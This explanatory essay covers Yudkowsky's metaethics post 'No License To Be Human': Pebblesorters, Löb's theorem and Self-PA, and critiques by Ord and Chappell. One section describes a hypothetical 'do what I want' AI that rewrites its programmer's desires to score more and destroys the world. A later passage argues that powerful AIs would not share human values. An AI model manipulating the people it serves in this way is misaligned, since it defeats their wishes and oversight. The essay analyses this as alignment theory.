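# Yudkowsky's "No License To Be Human": is right whatever humans want?

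## What view of morality does the post defend?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, published the moral philosophy essay "No License To Be Human" on the blog Overcoming Bias on 20 August 2008. Yudkowsky argues that an action does not become right because humans want it, or because a mind that examines its own values by its own standards ends up endorsing them. He also argues that humans do not disagree about morality with the Pebblesorters, an imaginary species that cares only about piling pebbles into heaps of the correct size, because only the humans are talking about morality.

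"No License To Be Human" is the thirty-seventh of 38 posts by Yudkowsky listed in the *Metaethics sequence*, an index on LessWrong, the discussion site that now hosts them. The posts develop a long argument, and most date from the summer of 2008. Yudkowsky wrote this one for people who had followed the others.

Metaethics is the study of what moral words mean and what, if anything, makes moral statements true. Whether to rob a bank and give the money to the poor is an ordinary ethical question; metaethics concerns what sort of fact the wrongness of the robbery would be. Moral cognitivism is the view that moral statements are true or false, so that "slavery is wrong" makes a claim, as "whales are mammals" does, rather than just expressing disgust. LessWrong's entry on metaethics loosely classes Yudkowsky as a cognitivist. Moral relativism is a family of views on which moral truth depends on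 a person, a group or a standard, so that the same act might be right relative to one society and wrong relative to another. Yudkowsky says he is not a relativist, which several of his readers found hard to believe.

### Does wanting something make it right?

In *The Meaning of Right*, the late July 2008 post where he first set out his whole position, Yudkowsky holds that no electron carries a tag with a moral value on it, and that evolution explains, in outline, where human morality came from. He also gives up on arguments that would move every possible mind. A machine that wanted only to maximise the number of paperclips would keep making them even after hearing the best moral argument ever made. That leaves human minds as the only place to look for the standard of right and wrong. This creates a difficulty, because in human minds we find people caring about things, and it seems that if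 they came to care about something else, that would be right instead.

Yudkowsky responds to the difficulty by separating where a standard is stored from what it is about. He imagines a mind that automatically sees every group of objects in terms of its remainder on division by five. Seventeen pebbles look "remainder-2-ish" to it, as an apple looks red to us. The pebbles have no extra physical property of remainder-ness, and the mind may not know how its own neurons calculate the remainder. Still, seventeen divided by five does leave a remainder of two, and anyone who says three is wrong.

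Yudkowsky thinks rightness is a property of that kind, but with a far longer computation behind it. The computation includes whether everyone survived, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and other considerations that nobody can list in full. It also includes the moral arguments that would change a person's mind if she heard them. Her present values are therefore an approximation, and she can be wrong about right and wrong, as people were when they thought they should enslave defeated enemies.

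What the computation does not take in is the person doing the judging. Yudkowsky's comparison is with the word "sexy". One can treat it as needing two inputs, an admirer and a thing admired, so that the answer varies with the admirer. Or one can let it stand for a single particular taste, which needs only the thing admired. He treats "right" in the second way. Suppose, he writes, that someone slips him a pill that makes him want to kill people. He might then go and kill people, and it would still be wrong, because the word he uses in describing that situation refers to the same list of questions as before. (Philosophers call a term that keeps its referent in this way a rigid designator.)

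### The AI that does what its programmer wants

Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford, summarized Yudkowsky's view as the claim that "I should X" means that I would attempt to X were I fully informed. The summary is plausible. If my present values only approximate the ones I would hold after hearing every argument, it seems natural to define "should" by what that better-informed version of me would do. Yudkowsky rejected the summary. He remarked that he had better explain the point again if a professional had missed it, and did so in *Morality as Fixed Computation* on 8 August 2008. The post begins with a machine because he was doing metaethics only in the hope of building an AI that would do what is right.

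Suppose a programmer gives a powerful AI the principle "do what I want", and the design goes about as well as one could hope, so that the AI gives high scores to outcomes in which the programmer wants something and that thing exists. Yudkowsky gives four examples of such scores.

| | 20 units of X exist | 30 units of Y exist |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer weakly desires X | +20 | 0 |
| Programmer strongly desires Y | 0 | +60 |

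The programmer starts in the top row, with a weak desire for X, which is hard to get. But the programmer's desire is part of the world, so the AI can change it, and the bottom right outcome scores three times as much as the top left. The AI therefore makes the programmer strongly want Y and then produces a great deal of Y, which might be iron atoms, since those are very stable. Yudkowsky says this destroys the world, though the AI has done exceptionally well by its own scoring.

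Yudkowsky does not think the design can be patched. Even if the AI ignores how strongly the programmer wants things, it gains by making him want whatever it can supply with near certainty. A rule against modifying the programmer would stop the AI from talking to him, because talking to people changes them. Banning a list of specific methods would give a superintelligent AI a reason to find one not on the list. The problem is how the AI judges futures. People do not think a future is good merely because the brains in it get what they want. If they did, they would happily ask to be altered to crave something easy to get.

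One reader of *Morality as Fixed Computation* doubted that last claim, arguing that ascetics train themselves to want less and that anyone would take a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. Another reader replied that such people change only what they want as a means to something else, and keep their terminal values, the things they value for their own sake. That seems right about the juice, since the drinker already valued both pleasure and health. It is less obviously right about an ascetic who tries to eliminate all desire, though even he presumably sees something good in the result besides its being easy to satisfy.

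Another reader suggested having the AI hold the desire constant and respond only to the quantity of the thing wanted. The AI would then score every future by what the programmer wanted at the start, whatever he later came to want, so it would no longer be following "do what I want" in the sense that caused the trouble. This is much closer to what Yudkowsky thinks people do when they make moral judgments.

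### Two calculators and a fixed question

Yudkowsky illustrates the contrast with two calculators. Someone presses "2", "+" and "3" on each. The first calculates the answer to "What is 2 + 3?", and the only correct answer is 5. The second calculates the answer to "What does this calculator output when you press '2', '+' and '3'?" Whether it displays 5, 7 or nine million, it is correct, because displaying a number makes that number the answer. The second calculator is not doing arithmetic, because it can never be wrong.

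The "do what I want" AI treats its programmer as a calculator of the second sort, whose every output is correct. Yudkowsky thinks people are like the first sort. If a woman deciding whether to move away from her sick father were trying to predict her own decision, whatever she decided would be correct, and she would have nothing to agonise about.

The first calculator cannot print out its own question, a limitation that explains much of what follows in the series. The question is extremely complicated, and the calculator cannot inspect its own transistors. To build a better machine that answers the same question, it would have to direct that machine to look inside the calculator and find the question there. Rewarding the new machine whenever its answer matches whatever the calculator is currently asking would be simpler, but it would bring back the second calculator, because the machine could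 then earn rewards by changing what the calculator asks. Similarly, finding out what the moral question is requires looking in human brains, but it doesn't follow that changing the brains would change the answer.

Yudkowsky writes that people use "right" to name "a fixed question, or perhaps a fixed framework". To say "I should X" is to say that X answers one very long question about what will keep my people safe, how everyone can have more fun and more control over their own lives, which jokes are funniest, and around a thousand other things. Doing whatever I want is not on the list. Although the question is fixed, a person's moral opinions can change. Arguments can alter her terminal values and even what she counts as a moral argument, but all of this grows from one particular starting point.

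This formula and Ord's will give the same verdicts in everyday cases, but they differ if the pill is so strong that no fact or argument can undo its effect. A man who has swallowed it would attempt to kill even if he were fully informed, so Ord's summary implies that he should. On Yudkowsky's account he should not, even though he is about to.

In his reply, Ord was partly glad that Yudkowsky had rejected the summary, because he thought the position it described was false. But he could not see where the particular question came from. He proposed calling the question that belongs to a person P "Q_P", so that when P says "I should X" she means that X answers Q_P. He then asked what generates Q_P, and whether, if P's preferences later change, she meant something different by "should" before the change or was mistaken at one of the two times. A list that begins with saving one's people and having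 more fun does not answer either question.

Tom McCabe, another commenter, raised a more disturbing version of the worry about time. He asked whether the AI should follow humanity's old preferences or its new ones if someone reprogrammed all humans, victims included, to enjoy murder. One reader answered that the AI would choose its actions by the earlier morality, which might or might not call for reversing the reprogramming. Treating morality as a fixed question suggests this answer, but the answer assumes that the question was fixed before the reprogramming.

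### The Pebblesorters

On 10 August Yudkowsky posted a parable, *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps*, about a species in the position of that first calculator. The Pebblesorters live to build correct heaps of pebbles and scatter incorrect ones, but they cannot say what makes a heap correct. Their early heaps were small, with 23 or 29 pebbles. Three thousand years ago the Great Leader Biko made a heap of 91 gemstones and proclaimed it correct, and his followers made many more like it. Over the following centuries the better educated came to feel that 91 was incorrect, and eventually the Pebblesorters scattered every such heap, including Biko's. Much later two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1957 pebbles. The war ended when a philosopher set a heap of 103 pebbles next to a heap of 19.

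Yudkowsky never uses the word "prime" in the story, so the reader has to notice that 91 is 7 × 13, that 1957 is 19 × 103, and that the heaps still considered correct all have a prime number of pebbles. This explains the Pebblesorters' history. They have been asking a fixed question without being able to state it. Their intuitions are reliable only for small heaps, and the philosopher who ended the war had in effect given a proof.

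The story also has sceptics, the Heap Relativists, who say that opinion about heaps has merely drifted with fashion and that nothing makes 91 really incorrect. They are wrong about this, because correct heaps are prime and 91 is 7 × 13. They are also the only Pebblesorters who worry about artificial intelligence, warning that an AI might decide that heaps of 8 are correct. Everyone else finds the idea absurd. They think a superintelligence would easily see that 8 is wrong, and that even a machine Biko had built to make heaps of 91 would, once it grew clever enough, rewrite its own goal to something sensible like 101 or 103. The machine would discover that 91 is not prime, but it would have no reason to care. The relativists therefore reach a sound prediction from a bad theory, while the majority go wrong because they conflate the claim that there is a truth about which heaps are correct with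 the claim that any sufficiently intelligent mind will care about it. Yudkowsky accepts the counterpart of the first claim for human morality and rejects the counterpart of the second.

A commenter on *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* objected that a superintelligence would easily work out that the Pebblesorters meant primes, so it would never build a heap of 8 if they programmed it to build "correct" heaps. That would be true if they had managed to give it the aim of doing what they meant by "correct", but the Pebblesorters in the story have not tried to do this. They plan to throw algorithms together at random on big computers until some kind of intelligence emerges.

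Yudkowsky returned to the idea in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares. Its fifth chapter opens with aliens who care about the exact number of stones in their nests. In a passage quoted in LessWrong's *IABIED misc discussion thread*, they use this example to argue that most powerful AIs built by anything like current methods would not choose a future full of happy, free people, much as most alien species would not choose homes with a large prime number of stones.

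Yudkowsky also used the parable to answer readers who kept telling him that human morality must be arbitrary if other minds could live by other standards. On 14 August 2008, he gave the Pebblesorters their own moral vocabulary, marked with a "p". A Pebblesorter who divides a heap of 38 into two heaps of 19 has done what is p-right. To a human the act is pointless, but the two don't disagree. The human can accept that the act was p-right, and the Pebblesorter can accept that it was pointless in the human sense. Natural selection is a real example of something that follows a different standard without contradicting human morality. It favours whatever spreads genes and does nothing to ease the pain of a dying gazelle.

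Of the two perspectives, Yudkowsky adopts the human one because he thinks it is right, not because it is human. He says that humans are better than Pebblesorters because humans care about sentient lives, while Pebblesorters are p-better than humans because they care about prime-numbered pebble heaps. He denies that this makes the two species equal, since "better" and "p-better" measure different things. Someone who asks which species is better is asking about things like lives and happiness, so a ranking by prime numbers is as irrelevant as a ranking by height.

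Yudkowsky acknowledges that a Pebblesorter could give the same speech with a "p" in front of every moral word. Some readers thought this symmetry amounted to relativism. Others thought it fair to give the human word a prefix too and proposed "h-right", a label he rejects in "No License To Be Human".

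## How does the post argue that being human does not make an action right?

By mid-August 2008, Yudkowsky had described morality as a "computation" and then as an "abstracted idealized dynamic", but many readers still took him to mean that people should do the human thing, or just do their own thing. On 19 August, the day before "No License To Be Human", he suggested that many readers misunderstood because they had not worked, as he had, with formal systems that look almost identical but behave very differently. That work had taught him to keep such ideas apart. The post begins its case against "h-right" with three such systems from arithmetic.

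### Three systems of arithmetic

Peano Arithmetic, or PA, is a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. Nobody has ever found a false theorem in it, so it seems safe to believe that PA is sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true. PA has no axiom to that effect. But logicians can code proofs as numbers, so for any sentence P, they can write the claim "if PA proves P, then P" in the language of arithmetic. Adding all these claims to PA as axioms gives a system Yudkowsky calls PA+1.

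PA+1 is stronger than PA. One of its new axioms is that if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. Since 0 is not 1, PA+1 can prove that PA does not prove 0 = 1, and so that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* derives this theorem from Gödel's first, which gives, for each consistent system of this kind, a sentence the system cannot prove. If the system could prove its own consistency, it could also prove that sentence.

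Self-PA has the axioms of PA and also, for every sentence P, the claim "if Self-PA proves P, then P". This definition looks circular because it mentions the system it defines. One reader showed how to build something very similar, using a technique of Gödel's to write a sentence that means, roughly, "adding me to PA gives a consistent theory".

PA+1 has axioms stating that whatever PA proves is true, while Self-PA's axioms state this about Self-PA itself. This makes Self-PA inconsistent because of Löb's theorem, which states that if PA proves "if P is provable, then P", then PA proves P. The theorem also holds for PA+1 and Self-PA, provided that "provable" means provable in the system in question. One of Self-PA's axioms is "if Self-PA proves 2 + 2 = 5, then 2 + 2 = 5". A system proves its own axioms, so by Löb's theorem Self-PA proves that 2 + 2 = 5. The same reasoning works for every other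 sentence, true or false. PA+1 avoids this problem because its corresponding axiom is about what PA proves, not what PA+1 proves.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff drew a proof of the theorem as a comic strip in *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* (2008). The proof relies on a sentence L, meaning "if this sentence is provable, then P". If a system has proved "if P is provable, then P", it can prove P as follows.

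1. If L is provable, then it is also provable that L is provable, since the system can check the proof.
2. L says that if L is provable, then P. So if L is provable, P is provable too.
3. If P is provable, then P. So if L is provable, then P.
4. Step 3 is exactly what L says, so the system has now proved L, and can prove that L is provable.
5. From steps 3 and 4, P follows.

*The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* ends with a puzzle in which Yudkowsky seems to use the theorem to show that every statement without a proof is true, and therefore that 2 = 1. The argument wrongly treats P as following from the mere assumption that "if P is provable, then P". The theorem requires the system to have proved that claim. If the system has only assumed the claim, step 4 of the proof fails, because deriving a statement from an assumption does not make the statement provable. Yudkowsky thinks people make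 a similar mistake about morality when they go from being moved by particular moral reasons to believing that whatever moves them is right.

He matches the systems to the two calculators from his earlier post, and adds a third.

| System | What it assumes | Question the matching calculator answers |
|---|---|---|
| PA | The axioms of arithmetic | What is 2 + 3? |
| PA+1 | The same axioms, and that PA is sound | What does the first calculator answer for 2 + 3? |
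| Self-PA | The axioms of PA, and that Self-PA is sound | What do I answer for 2 + 3? |

The calculator that matches PA+1 might work out its answer by tracing the first calculator's transistors. It will still display 5, and it may even be quicker if it can find a shortcut that provably gives the same results. So there is nothing wrong with reasoning about a calculator, or about one's own mind. The mistake is to count an output as correct merely because it is the output. Neither Self-PA nor its matching calculator can be used to find out what 2 + 3 is, though the match between them is a little loose. The calculator gives one answer, which is automatically correct, while Self-PA proves every answer at once, and most of them are false.

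### Maps and Anti-Inductors

Yudkowsky says that he is human and has a roughly human morality, but he does not think that acting in a human way licenses anything. Before defending this, he makes a similar point about beliefs. A mind has reflective coherence when it examines its own beliefs or values by its own standards and endorses them, and one might hope that such a mind would be right.

Yudkowsky's counterexample uses street maps. If five people explore a city and each draws a map, the maps will mostly agree, because there is only one city. If a man sits at home with the blinds closed, invents a map and copies it four times, his five maps will agree perfectly but be useless. Yudkowsky had used a version of this example in July 2008 in *My Kind of Reflection*, where he argued that consistency is a side effect of trying to get things right, not a special sign of having succeeded.

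Agreement can still be evidence, since five explorers who never spoke to one another would be unlikely to invent the same street. But a mind that checks itself is more like the man with the copies, because it does the checking with the same faculty that is in doubt. Philosophers have long argued about coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by fitting together, and about whether coherent beliefs are more likely to be true. In the chapter *Coherentism*, the philosopher of science John Norton judges that attempts to settle this with probability theory are premature, because the notion of coherence is still too unclear. Yudkowsky needs only the weaker point that beliefs can agree perfectly and still be false.

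His other example is the Anti-Inductors, from another post that July, *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*. They expect the past not to repeat, so each time a coin lands heads, they think heads is less likely on the next toss. When asked why they keep using a method that has always failed, they reply that it has never worked before, which by their standards is an excellent reason to expect it to work now.

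Their calculations may contain no mistakes. Suppose someone draws nine balls from an urn, three red and six white, and wants to know the probability that the next will be red. If she thinks the maker of the urn chose the proportion of red balls at random, the answer is 4/11, because the draws suggest that the urn is mostly white. If she thinks the urn began with ten red balls and ten white, the answer is 7/11, because seven of the eleven balls left are red. The same draws can therefore make red more or less likely, depending on her starting assumption. Similarly, someone who was certain that each sunrise used up one of a limited number of slips in a barrel would grow less confident every morning that the sun would rise the next day, without breaking any law of probability.

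Some readers doubted that a mind could be completely anti-inductive, since it would presumably have to expect its own habits to stop working too. The barrel example avoids this objection because it requires only one assumption that no observation can overturn.

Humans also defend induction by saying that it has worked so far, and Yudkowsky does not claim to have a defence that would persuade a mind with no inductive habits. He still thinks humans are in a better position than a sheet of paper with two sentences written on it, one saying that everything on the sheet is true and the other that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. Nothing connects the sheet to the atom. If trusting it worked, people could learn about atoms without leaving the living room. Human brains, however, plausibly came to match the world through natural selection, which would soon have eliminated animals that consistently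 expected the opposite of what usually happens.

Yudkowsky argues that reflection works for people because they started with fairly sound standards, including rough instincts for induction and simplicity. He calls this starting point an "epistemic gift". Thor once seemed a simpler explanation of lightning than Maxwell's equations. Using those instincts, people learned that the universe runs on equations, and they changed their idea of what counts as simple. A mind whose standards were entirely wrong would have nothing to start such repairs with.

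Yudkowsky admits that humans use their own standards to judge that those standards are sound. The Anti-Inductors could also examine themselves and claim an epistemic gift, and he responds that they would be wrong and he is right. He asks anyone who finds this philosophically indefensible to consider whether it is true all the same. He says he trusts induction and a preference for simple theories, not whatever method he happens to be using. Similarly, PA proves only what follows from its own axioms, not from any axioms someone might choose. He hopes this makes him like PA+1 rather than Self-PA.

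### What the Pebblesorters are talking about

The moral argument is similar. The Pebblesorters start out like PA, with particular judgments and no general principle. They can see that a heap of 91 pebbles is incorrect if someone lays it out in 13 rows of 7, but it has never occurred to them that correct heaps are prime. Yudkowsky supposes that somebody then shows them a test for primality, and that they recognise it with relief as a wonderful way to find correct heaps. They now endorse the standard they were already using, so their values are reflectively coherent.

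If coherence were enough to make values right, the Pebblesorters would be authorities on right and wrong, and humans would have a moral dispute with them. Yudkowsky thinks there is no such dispute, citing the different arguments that change minds in each species. Pebblesorters are persuaded by rows of pebbles. Humans respond to arguments that hatred makes people harm themselves in order to harm others more, or that without a credible threat of retaliation some people would do great damage for a small gain. Pebbles are irrelevant to those arguments, which are in turn irrelevant to whether 91 is prime. Yudkowsky expects anyone who compares the two kinds of argument to conclude that the Pebblesorters are talking about prime numbers and the humans are talking about what is right. He concedes that he may have added to the confusion by calling the Pebblesorters' standard "p-right", which sounds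 like a kind of rightness but refers only to primality.

### Why not "h-right"?

Yudkowsky says he deliberately left the human word "right" without a prefix. To him, "h-right" sounds as though there were a general license to be human, and an action were justified because humans do that sort of thing. In his view, actions are justified by the considerations that make up his fixed question, such as saving lives, and "humans approve of it" is not one of them.

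Someone who says that torture is wrong because it causes agony has given a reason that would still hold if everyone came to enjoy torturing people. Human disapproval could not be the reason in that case, because people would have stopped disapproving of torture.

People can respond to the better kind of reason without ever having listed their values. A man may comfort a crying child but feel nothing about the general statement that happiness is good. Yudkowsky compares him to PA, which proves particular theorems but not the general claim that everything it proves is true. Someone who has thought about a list of their values and endorses them is more like PA+1. A person like Self-PA would believe that whatever she values is right because she values it.

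Yudkowsky also reverses the explanation that "h-right" suggests. He denies that happiness matters because humans value it, and says instead that humans have received a "moral gift", since they started out caring about happiness and not just about prime heaps of pebbles. Nobody gave them this gift; natural selection produced it through a long, bloody and aimless process. Someone who knew every physical fact about that process but cared about nothing would see no blessing in the result. It looks like a gift only to someone who already thinks that friendship and happiness are good.

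### How far does the analogy go?

Löb's theorem shows that a sufficiently strong system, such as PA, cannot guarantee the truth of all its own theorems and remain consistent. In *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, Willard (2011) studies systems that use an axiom to assert their own consistency in a limited form.

The theorem is also about proof, while people mostly reason with degrees of confidence. A later post, *Trusting Yourself (Formally)*, raises the case of an agent that is only 99% sure of its own correctness. Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2013 with *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, which presents a probabilistic way around the difficulty. By then his concern was practical, because if a mathematical system can prove the soundness only of weaker systems, an AI that designed its successors in the most obvious way would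 seem to need each one to rely on weaker mathematics than the last.

Yudkowsky did not think he had proved anything about human minds. He wrote on 19 August that he had tried and failed to show that using induction to support induction is inconsistent. He suspected that it might be valid, and said that Löb's theorem might not apply directly. He still thought it important to distinguish trusting a fixed framework from trusting oneself.

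That caution is justified, because Self-PA is inconsistent and the moral theory he opposes is not. Suppose a woman believes that an action is right whenever humans, after full reflection, want it done. Her theory does not commit her to every moral claim and its opposite. It does imply that murder would be right if humans came to want it after full reflection. Most people will find that repugnant, but it is not a contradiction. The logic illustrates that her view oddly makes the final judges incapable of being mistaken, but she can accept that oddity.

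The Pebblesorters don't refute her either. They are a good counterexample to the claim that coherence alone makes values right, at least for anyone who agrees that sorting pebbles is not a moral achievement. But she can reply that values must be both coherent and human to be right, which excludes the Pebblesorters' values. To answer her, Yudkowsky has to rely on his earlier claim that "right" refers to a fixed question in which human approval plays no part. "No License To Be Human" makes that claim easier to understand, and its discussion of "h-right" shows why someone might want to accept it, but most of the argument for it is in the earlier posts.

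Yudkowsky calls the moral half of the argument only "sort-of" similar to the half about belief. The biggest difference is that only one of his two imaginary species is failing at its own goal. The Anti-Inductors are trying to predict the world, and they admit that their method has never worked. The Pebblesorters are trying to build prime heaps, and they get better at it over the centuries. They will never see a prediction fail or a heap collapse in a way that gives them reason to think they should have cared about happiness. So the Anti-Inductors show that a coherent mind can be mistaken about something it is trying to get right, but the Pebblesorters are not mistaken at all.

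One reader of the post noted that the moral gift is supposed to look like a gift only to those who already have it, and asked whether the same is true of the epistemic gift. In one respect it is, since people can judge their reasoning only by using it. But an animal that predicts badly will tend to starve whatever it thinks of its own methods, so induction has an advantage that does not depend on anyone approving of it. Friendship may also have helped our ancestors survive, but on Yudkowsky's view that explains only why humans care about friendship, not why it is good.

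## What fixes the meaning of "right", and can people then disagree about it?

None of this answers Toby Ord, who had asked where the fixed question comes from. Something must have attached the word "right" to that question rather than another, such as whether a number is prime. Readers who tried to explain this link borrowed two ideas from the philosophy of language, rigid designation and reference-fixing.

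### Names, water and the metre

In lectures he gave in 1970, the American philosopher Saul Kripke argued that names work differently from descriptions. "The inventor of bifocals" refers to whoever invented them, so if someone else had invented them before Benjamin Franklin, the description would have referred to that person. But the name "Benjamin Franklin" still refers to Franklin when we say that he might have become a candle-maker and never invented anything. In Kripke's terms, the name is a rigid designator.

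"Water" seems to be rigid too. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is a different chemical, XYZ. The usual verdict is that Twin Earth has no water, because our word picks out H2O even when we describe a place where something else fills the lakes. The inhabitants who call XYZ "water" are not making a mistake, because their word picks out XYZ. A rigid word picks out the same thing in every situation a speaker uses it to describe, but other speakers can use the same word for something else.

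The thing that determines what a word refers to need not be part of what people talk about when they use the word. Kripke's example was the metal bar in Paris that once defined the metre. If someone had heated the bar, it would have become longer than a metre, but the length we call a metre would not have changed. The bar determined which length "metre" refers to, but a carpenter who says that a door is two metres high is not talking about the bar.

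### Chappell's reconstruction

In 2011 the philosopher Richard Chappell suggested, in comments on LessWrong, that desires are related to "right" roughly as the bar is related to "metre". He restated Yudkowsky's view as two claims:

1. "Right" means, roughly, "promotes X, Y and Z", where these are goods outside the speaker's head, such as other people's lives and happiness.
2. The word means this because the speaker, suitably idealised, values X, Y and Z.

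The idealisation, which Chappell found somewhat mysterious, presumably allows for ignorance and for moral arguments the speaker has not yet heard. On this reading, a woman who says a rescue was right is talking about the life it saved. Her own values are relevant only to explaining why her word has that meaning.

The reconstruction's answer to Ord is that P's idealised values determine which question is P's. It also suggests that if an argument changed P's preferences, she was mistaken before, because her idealised values already took that argument into account. If a drug changed them in a way that no argument could, the reconstruction suggests that her word "should" now means something else.

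Readers in 2008 discussed a pill that everyone takes and that leaves them all sincerely approving of murder. When we describe that future in our own language, murder there is still wrong, as it was when Yudkowsky imagined taking such a pill himself. But if the pill has changed the takers' basic values, it has also changed what their word "right" refers to, so "murder is right" may be true in their language without contradicting us. Chappell made the same point about a murderous version of himself, "KillerRichard", who could truly say that murder is right while the two Richards merely talked past each other. If the pill has only given its takers a false belief, for instance that victims wake up somewhere nicer, their idealised values are the same as ours and the sentence is false.

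Chappell saw some merit in this theory. Because people's present values fix what "right" refers to, nobody can make an outcome right by changing what people want. This avoids the problem with the AI that does what its programmer wants. The theory also needs no facts beyond those that science can study. But Chappell did not accept it. He thought that anyone who wanted only such facts would do better with error theory, the view that moral statements try to describe something that does not exist.

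### "I don't care about the word"

In his December 2012 essay *By Which It May Be Judged*, Yudkowsky imagines three people who find a pie at the same moment. Zaire wants all of it, Yancy thinks a third each is fair, and Xannon thinks fairness means taking equal account of everyone's ideas about what is fair. Yudkowsky sides with Yancy. He argues that Xannon's proposal is circular, like defining the counting numbers as whatever anyone thinks is a number. That definition sounds sensible only because we already have the numbers in mind. Equal division works here like an axiom, by showing what the conversation is about.

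Yudkowsky concludes that fairness and rightness are logical entities, as numbers are, and can't be found by searching the physical universe. He argues that no physical change, even to a great stone tablet on which morality was written, would make it good to slaughter babies, so rightness is not a physical thing. If Kripke was correct, this conclusion doesn't follow, because no physical change would make water anything other than H2O, yet water is physical.

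Several philosophers had told Yudkowsky that his position sounded like rigid designation, but he wrote in the essay that he did not see it that way. Someone who thinks of geometry on hearing the word "numbers" has connected the sound to a different logical entity, he wrote, and has not said anything false. He cared about fairness, whatever people called it.

Critics in the comments said Yudkowsky had misunderstood the term "rigid designator", and they were right. "George Washington" can be a rigid designator even if some people use that name for a different man. Yudkowsky's example of the confused listener isn't a problem for rigid designation, and neither are the inhabitants of Twin Earth.

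Chappell then explained that the term was meant only to show how desires could fix the reference of moral words without being part of what those words are about. Yudkowsky said this all sounded good, but he wanted to hear it again without the word "reference", since reference is not a basic ingredient of the world and must reduce to something else. He was also uneasy about explaining how moral concepts "came to pick out" certain properties. To him, that was like explaining how the idea of a next number came to pick out the natural numbers. He would rather ask how moral concepts gained the power to move us.

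So the two men were close on the structure of the view. They still differed on whether Ord's question needs the kind of answer Chappell gave. Yudkowsky wanted to describe morality without mentioning anyone's psychology, but it is hard to see how an explanation of what a human word means could leave psychology out.

### Three objections

Chappell's first objection is that people with different basic values can really disagree. Suppose Bob opposes abortion, Jane supports it, and no further information would change either's mind. It seems one of them could still be wrong. On the reconstruction, if their idealised values differ on this point, both are speaking truly, so neither is wrong.

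The second objection is that, on this view, anyone who understood how "right" gets its meaning could know, before any moral thinking, that her own basic values were right, whatever they turned out to be. In the same way, someone who uses a bar to define the metre knows, without measuring it, that the bar is one metre long. Chappell found such moral infallibility implausible.

Readers answered both objections by pointing out that nobody knows the full output of the computation that "right" names, so a person can be wrong about it, as the Pebblesorters were about 91. Two people who share the computation can disagree about the result and have good reason to argue. One reader added that humans are so prone to self-deception that being sure of "the correct extrapolation of my values" is almost no evidence about whether a particular value belongs in it.

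Chappell replied that this made room only for superficial errors, such as being wrong about the best means to an agreed end. If Bob and Jane knew all the facts and everything that follows from their values, neither could be mistaken about morality. Yet it still seems possible to ask whether the values we would reach after unlimited reflection are good.

He called this a variation on the open question argument, which the English philosopher G. E. Moore published in 1903. Sayre-McCord (1997), in *'Good' On Twin Earth*, illustrates it with the proposal that to be good is to be something we desire to desire. Someone who understands this proposal can still sensibly ask whether what we desire to desire is good, and Moore thought the same was true of any such definition. Sayre-McCord notes that philosophers have since become less impressed by the argument, because two terms can differ in meaning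 and still refer to the same property. Water is H2O, for example, even though people once wondered whether it was.

Yudkowsky argued that the question feels open because people cannot read their own source code. Even if someone wrote out the complete and correct formula for rightness, readers would not recognise it as theirs and would still wonder whether it was really right. That seems a good reason to distrust the feeling when the formula is a million pages long. It is less helpful against Chappell, because people also doubt whether "what I would value after unlimited reflection" is really right, and that phrase is short and easy to understand.

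The third objection is that desires should not fix the reference of moral words at all. Chappell found it implausible that "right" simply means what I want, and just as implausible that it means promoting happiness because I want happiness. One reader replied with Yudkowsky's own argument that there is nowhere to look for morality except in minds, so nothing but desires could fix the reference. On this view, if an objective morality has to come from somewhere else, there cannot be one. Chappell answered that this was no reason to prefer Yudkowsky's theory to error theory.

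Each side gives up something that most people believe. The error theorist has to deny that torture is wrong, at least in the ordinary sense of "wrong". Yudkowsky can say that torture is wrong, but he has to accept that Bob and Jane may be discussing different things. His loss seems smaller if people like Bob and Jane are rare, and if the only minds that mean something different from us by "right" are very strange ones.

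### Moral Twin Earth

The American philosophers Horgan and Timmons had published a thought experiment in 1991 and 1992 that makes the loss look larger. *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (Horgan and Timmons 1996) describes the theory that the experiment was meant to refute, drawn largely from the moral realist Richard Boyd. According to this theory, "good" works like "water" and rigidly designates the natural property that causally regulates people's use of the word. A property regulates a word's use, roughly, if its effects on people tend over time to make what they say with the word more nearly true of that property. Boyd suggested that the property might be a cluster of things that meet human needs, such as love, friendship, health and control over one's own life, which is very like Yudkowsky's list.

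Moral Twin Earth is a planet much like ours, except that a different property regulates its practices of praise and blame. In the version in Chappell's blog post *Moral Twin Earth* (2011), the property on our planet is maximising happiness. On the other planet, it is conformity to Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. Suppose we say that it is right to tell a lie that will make many people happier, and people on the other planet say that it is wrong. On a theory like Boyd's, both statements can be true, because the two communities use "right" for different properties.

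Most people feel that the communities disagree, but don't feel this about the original Twin Earth, where a quarrel over whether "water" is H2O would end once both sides learned some chemistry. Horgan and Timmons conclude that moral words do not work like "water". They call a theory chauvinistic if it ties a word's meaning so tightly to one group's use that it implies there is no disagreement where a genuine one exists.

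Idealised values fix the reference of "right" in Yudkowsky's theory, whereas causal regulation fixes it in Boyd's. But Horgan and Timmons believe that their recipe applies generally, so that whatever fixes the reference of "right", someone can imagine a planet where it picks out something else. Yudkowsky had already imagined such a planet, that of the Pebblesorters, and he argued that they and humans do not disagree about what is right.

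The two stories probably produce different reactions because the Pebblesorters are so odd. Their word for correct heaps guides what they do, but it has no connection with keeping promises or hurting people, whereas the people of Moral Twin Earth use "right" almost exactly as we do. The Pebblesorters example makes it easy to accept that some minds are not talking about morality. But the reconstruction implies that this is true of everyone whose idealised values differ from ours, and the example does not make that easy to accept.

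Some defenders of moral realism answer that all possible agents would converge on one morality if suitably idealised. Chappell's post raises a dilemma for this view. If idealising people means only making them informed and consistent, those who start with different values may well end up with different ones. If it also means giving them good moral judgement, the theory assumes what it was supposed to explain. Yudkowsky cannot give this answer in any case, since he believes that a machine devoted to paperclips would never converge with us.

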